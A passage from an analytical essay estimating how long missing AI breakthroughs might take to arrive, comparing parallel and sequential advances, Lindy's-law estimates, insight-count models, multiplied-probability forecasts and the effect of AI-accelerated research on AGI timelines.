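where e^(−t/3) is the chance that it is still missing. For five years, p is 81%.

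If an agent needs three advances and separate teams look for them from the start, all three have to arrive in time. The chance of that is p × p × p, or 53%. If nobody can start on an advance until the previous one is finished, the chance falls to 23%. With x = t/3, the formula for that case is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

The terms in the bracket cover the ways of falling short, which are finding none, one or two of the advances in time.

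| What the agent needs | Chance within five years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One advance | 81% | 3 years |
| Three advances, pursued in parallel | 53% | 5.5 years |
| Three advances, in strict sequence | 23% | 9 years |

The parallel search takes longer than three years because it ends only when the slowest of the three searches does. With all three running, the first advance arrives after one year on average, the second takes another year and a half, and the last takes three more years.

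Whether the advances can be found in parallel therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Going from one advance to three in parallel adds two and a half years, and having to find the three in sequence adds another three and a half. An agent that runs a company probably requires some advances that can be found in parallel and some that must come in sequence. In LeCun's design, work on sub-goals has to wait for the world model, but other researchers can improve memory in the meantime.

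Some advances may also be alternatives. If Byrnes's algorithm, LeCun's machine and an LLM that learns on the job would each be enough, the date depends on which arrives first. If each took three years on average, the average wait for the first would be only one year. So it's important to check whether a list of three advances means that all three are needed or that any one is enough.

Ordinary engineering takes time too, but it can overlap with the search. If engineering needs another three years anyway, researchers often find a single advance before the engineering is finished, so it delays the agent by only 1.1 years on average. Three in parallel delay it by 2.8 years, and three in sequence by 6.1. These figures assume that a new method works as soon as someone finds it, so any time needed to scale it up would add to the delay.

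### Alexander's estimate

Three years is only an example, although it matches Besiroglu and Erdil's historical rate of one major ability every three years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has estimated the wait for a larger advance, in response to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In May 2026 the transformer was nine years old and nothing as revolutionary had replaced it. He therefore put the median wait for the next paradigm of that size at nine years, with a 25% chance that it would come within three. For a paradigm as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he put the median wait at 16 years, with a 25% chance that it would come within about five.

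The arithmetic is right. If T years have passed without a successor, the chance that one arrives in the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The reasoning is that, without other information, the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait. There is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter, in which case the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of the wait and at most three years remain. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a 22% chance that a trend in AI ends within two years, which matches the formula's result for a trend that has lasted seven years.

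The result changes a lot if the company needs more than one such paradigm. If it needs two, pursued in parallel and with independent timing, the chance of getting both within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the median wait is about 22 years. The table compares Lindy's law with a constant chance per year that gives an average wait of nine years.

| Paradigms needed | Within 3 years, Lindy | Within 3 years, constant chance | Median, Lindy | Median, constant chance |
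|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 28% | 9 years | 6 years |
| Two | 6% | 8% | 22 years | 11 years |
| Three | 2% | 2% | 35 years | 14 years |

Lindy's law and a constant chance of discovery give nearly the same forecasts for the next three years. They differ much more about long waits, because under Lindy's law each year without a discovery is a sign that the discovery is hard. If no new paradigm had appeared by May 2027, the median wait for one would rise to ten years under Lindy's law but remain six under a constant chance.

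Alexander's argument shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply a wait of decades. But his 25% chance within three years covers any paradigm as large as the transformer, and the next one might not help an agent run a company. If there is an even chance that it supplies the right ability, the chance of getting that ability within three years drops to about 13%. The estimate also depends on the size of the missing advance. For the next standard breakthrough, Lindy's law gave a median wait of only two years, counting from the first reasoning models in 2024.

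Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule predicts. New ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and he thinks this keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has risen unusually fast, and AI may soon add to it. He also points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, whereas the compute is now already in place. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a large company could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

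The point about compute is strong, especially if new methods gain from scale as the transformer did. But an agent that learns a business also has to practise over long periods, because more chips won't speed up some of the results it learns from, such as whether a customer renews a contract.

He also argues that AI companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling LLMs keeps producing results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then renewed progress. That timeline is harder to accept, because if companies aren't pursuing new paradigms now, few people may be working on the one they will need. A few months would be enough only if a good proposal already exists.

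### A list of past insights

The Median Group, a research group, tried to estimate how many discoveries remain instead of guessing when the next will come. Its model, first published in 2018, works like this:

1. List the past insights that led to present AI, with their dates. The model counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM.
2. Fit a straight line to the number of insights since 1945.
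3. Guess what share of all the necessary insights people have already found. A user can enter a guess or use a Pareto distribution, the kind of curve behind Alexander's estimate.
4. Extend the line until the total reaches 100%.

Epoch AI reviewed timeline models in about 2022 and reported that this one gave an 8% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050 and a 15% chance by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000.

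A simplified version shows how much depends on the guess in step 3. If insights have arrived at a steady rate since 1945, and f is the share already found, the remaining wait is

81 × (1 − f) / f years

counting from 2026. If people have found 95% of the insights, the wait is about four years. It is 20 years if they have found 80%, and 81 years if they have found half. Nothing in the list of past insights can show which of these shares is right, because the total includes insights that nobody has had yet.

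The straight line is questionable too. Epoch AI notes that the line is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if more money and people speed up discovery. Its staff gave the model a weight of 3% when they combined five such models. The list is still a useful check on very low counts, because anyone who thinks only one insight is missing has to explain why such a long series should end with the next one.

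### Multiplying ten steps

A forecaster can also list every step that has to happen before a certain year, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier steps succeed, and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
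| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
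| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities is right if every step is necessary, and it is also how we got the 53% for three parallel advances. But a long chain magnifies small errors. If each of ten estimates is too low by a sixth, the product is too low by a factor of about six. Each estimate should also assume that the other steps succeed, which is easy to forget. For example, a world that has just invented AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world.

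Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves and admit that ten multiplied probabilities are "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they adjusted for the earlier steps. For example, they assume much faster construction of chip factories than they otherwise would, but also a higher risk of war and regulation.

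That answer is fair as far as the method goes, but some of the steps remain doubtful. Only the first two are breakthroughs in the sense used here, and the chance of getting both is put at 24%. If one advance supplied both the algorithms and the fast learning, the chance could be as high as 60%. The 16% for running costs depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, while Erdil uses 10¹⁵. If Erdil is right, the cost of hardware is much less of an obstacle.

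The target also accounts for much of the low result. An agent that runs a software company doesn't need robots, can cost more than $25 an hour and doesn't require a massive expansion of chip production. Removing those three steps raises the product from 0.4% to about 9%. The 9% still accounts for several things that could stop progress after the inventions exist, such as war and regulation, which a count of breakthroughs leaves out.

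### When AI does the research

All these estimates change if AI speeds up the search. If research goes twice as fast from the start, the chance of finding a single three-year advance within five years rises from 81% to 96%. For three that must be found one after another, it rises from 23% to 65%. Whether AI can do research therefore matters most to people who think many advances are missing.

Later advances may also be harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that advances can still arrive faster and faster if the speed of research grows by more than the difficulty. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the last, but research becomes three times as fast after each one. If the first takes three years, the second takes two and the third takes 16 months.

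*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, describes when such a process could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute. The condition is

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

Each ε is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

- **ε₁** is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them further. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find.
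- **ε₂** is the effect of more capable AI on that rate of improvement.
- **ε₃** is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.

If ε₁ is 0.4, for example, the feedback through AI has to contribute more than 0.6, and even fully automated research could fall short of that.

From the available data, Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by 4. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A reasonable first estimate is that AI speeds up research but does not yet sustain the acceleration,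 though the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to rely on.

How soon a missing breakthrough arrives also depends on what kind of research speeds up. The paper allows that AI could get much better at optimising AI research benchmarks but hardly any better at other valuable work. AI could then make LLMs ten times cheaper without finding a new learning method.

More AI researchers won't necessarily produce proportionally faster progress, because research can get harder as a field advances. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), cites an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks. The report concludes that the increasing difficulty of research might be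 only a minor obstacle.

But copies can repeat one another's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that two factories make twice as many goods as one, while two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers would make it about four times as fast.

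Genewein and colleagues accept that even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. That could seriously limit progress on learning on the job. If each test of a new method takes a month of real work, ten tests in a row take ten months, however many researchers there are. Good simulations would shorten the tests, but developers would still need to check that a method that works in a simulated company also works in a real one.

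### Whether AI can invent what it lacks

The AI Futures model, by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, tries to put these effects together. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it has three stages:

1. AI automates an AI company's coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons, adjusted for growth in compute and staff and for help from AI.
2. AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher. Research taste means choosing directions and experiments well and learning from the results.
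3. Fully automated research leads to superintelligence, or runs out of steam until more compute arrives.

The model's median date for a superhuman coder was about three to five years later than in the forecasters' earlier model. The largest reason was that they now expected less help from AI before it fully automates coding. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's own median for automated coding was mid-2032 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2030. Both shortened their estimates in 2026.

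What happens after that depends mainly on taste. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before. Taste has been a weakness of agents so far, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Kokotajlo thinks continual learning and data efficiency may be real gaps, but he isn't sure that AI must close either one to automate AI research. An AI company could pool the experience of all its agents, update the weights regularly and quickly build new training environments. If that makes research much faster, he expects the paradigm shifts to follow soon after.

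The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues the opposite. It predicts that slow-learning AGI will arrive in about 2028 to 2032, but argues that such systems probably wouldn't find a better way to learn much sooner than people would. On this view, it is fairly plausible that nobody will invent anything substantially new until 2040–2050.

These views differ on whether an AI can invent an ability it lacks. People invented machines that calculate far better than they do, so lacking an ability doesn't in general prevent inventing it. The specific problem is judging which unfamiliar idea is worth a month of experiments. If agents can't do this, people will still have to choose the ideas, even if agents speed up coding enormously. Research would then save only the time people had spent on coding, and its pace would depend on experiments and people's judgment about ideas.

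Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, but only after four years. If one advance is missing and would take 3 years on average at today's speed, the average wait falls to 2.3 years. If three such advances are needed in sequence, it falls from 9 years to 4.3, because most of the work happens at the higher speed. The number of advances would still affect the date, but much less. If automating research requires one of the missing advances, the speed-up can't begin until people have made that advance themselves.

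### What current forecasts do with the count

Most forecasts don't include a count of breakthroughs. The AI Futures model extrapolates a trend, and Kokotajlo wonders whether it should instead include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. Lifland gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all mental work, could presumably run a company, so his estimate implies that any missing advances would probably arrive in those three years, however many there are.

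Genewein and colleagues describe continual learning, much longer contexts and better decisions by agents as "evolutions" of the present paradigm, and expect AGI to require some of them. They distinguish these from true paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture, which they consider "near impossible" to predict and for which they give no dates.

Aggregate forecasts reveal even less about how many breakthroughs remain. In late 2025, the average forecast from two forecasting sites gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. None of these figures shows whether the forecasters expected no breakthroughs or several quick ones.

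The late dates in a forecast may reflect the number of breakthroughs still needed. Epoch AI's review found that models based on broad historical patterns gave a substantial chance that AGI is centuries away. It suggested that these long waits mostly represent futures in which AGI requires several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Lifland's forecast for automated coding also has a long tail, with a median of 2032 but a 10% chance of a date after 2085.

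A simple calculation shows how uncertainty about the count can produce that shape. Suppose ordinary engineering needs three years, and a forecaster gives a 40% chance that no new paradigm is needed, 40% that one is and 20% that two are. With Alexander's nine-year median for each paradigm, the median wait is three years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 61 years. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from no new paradigms to two, the median rises to almost six years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 78.
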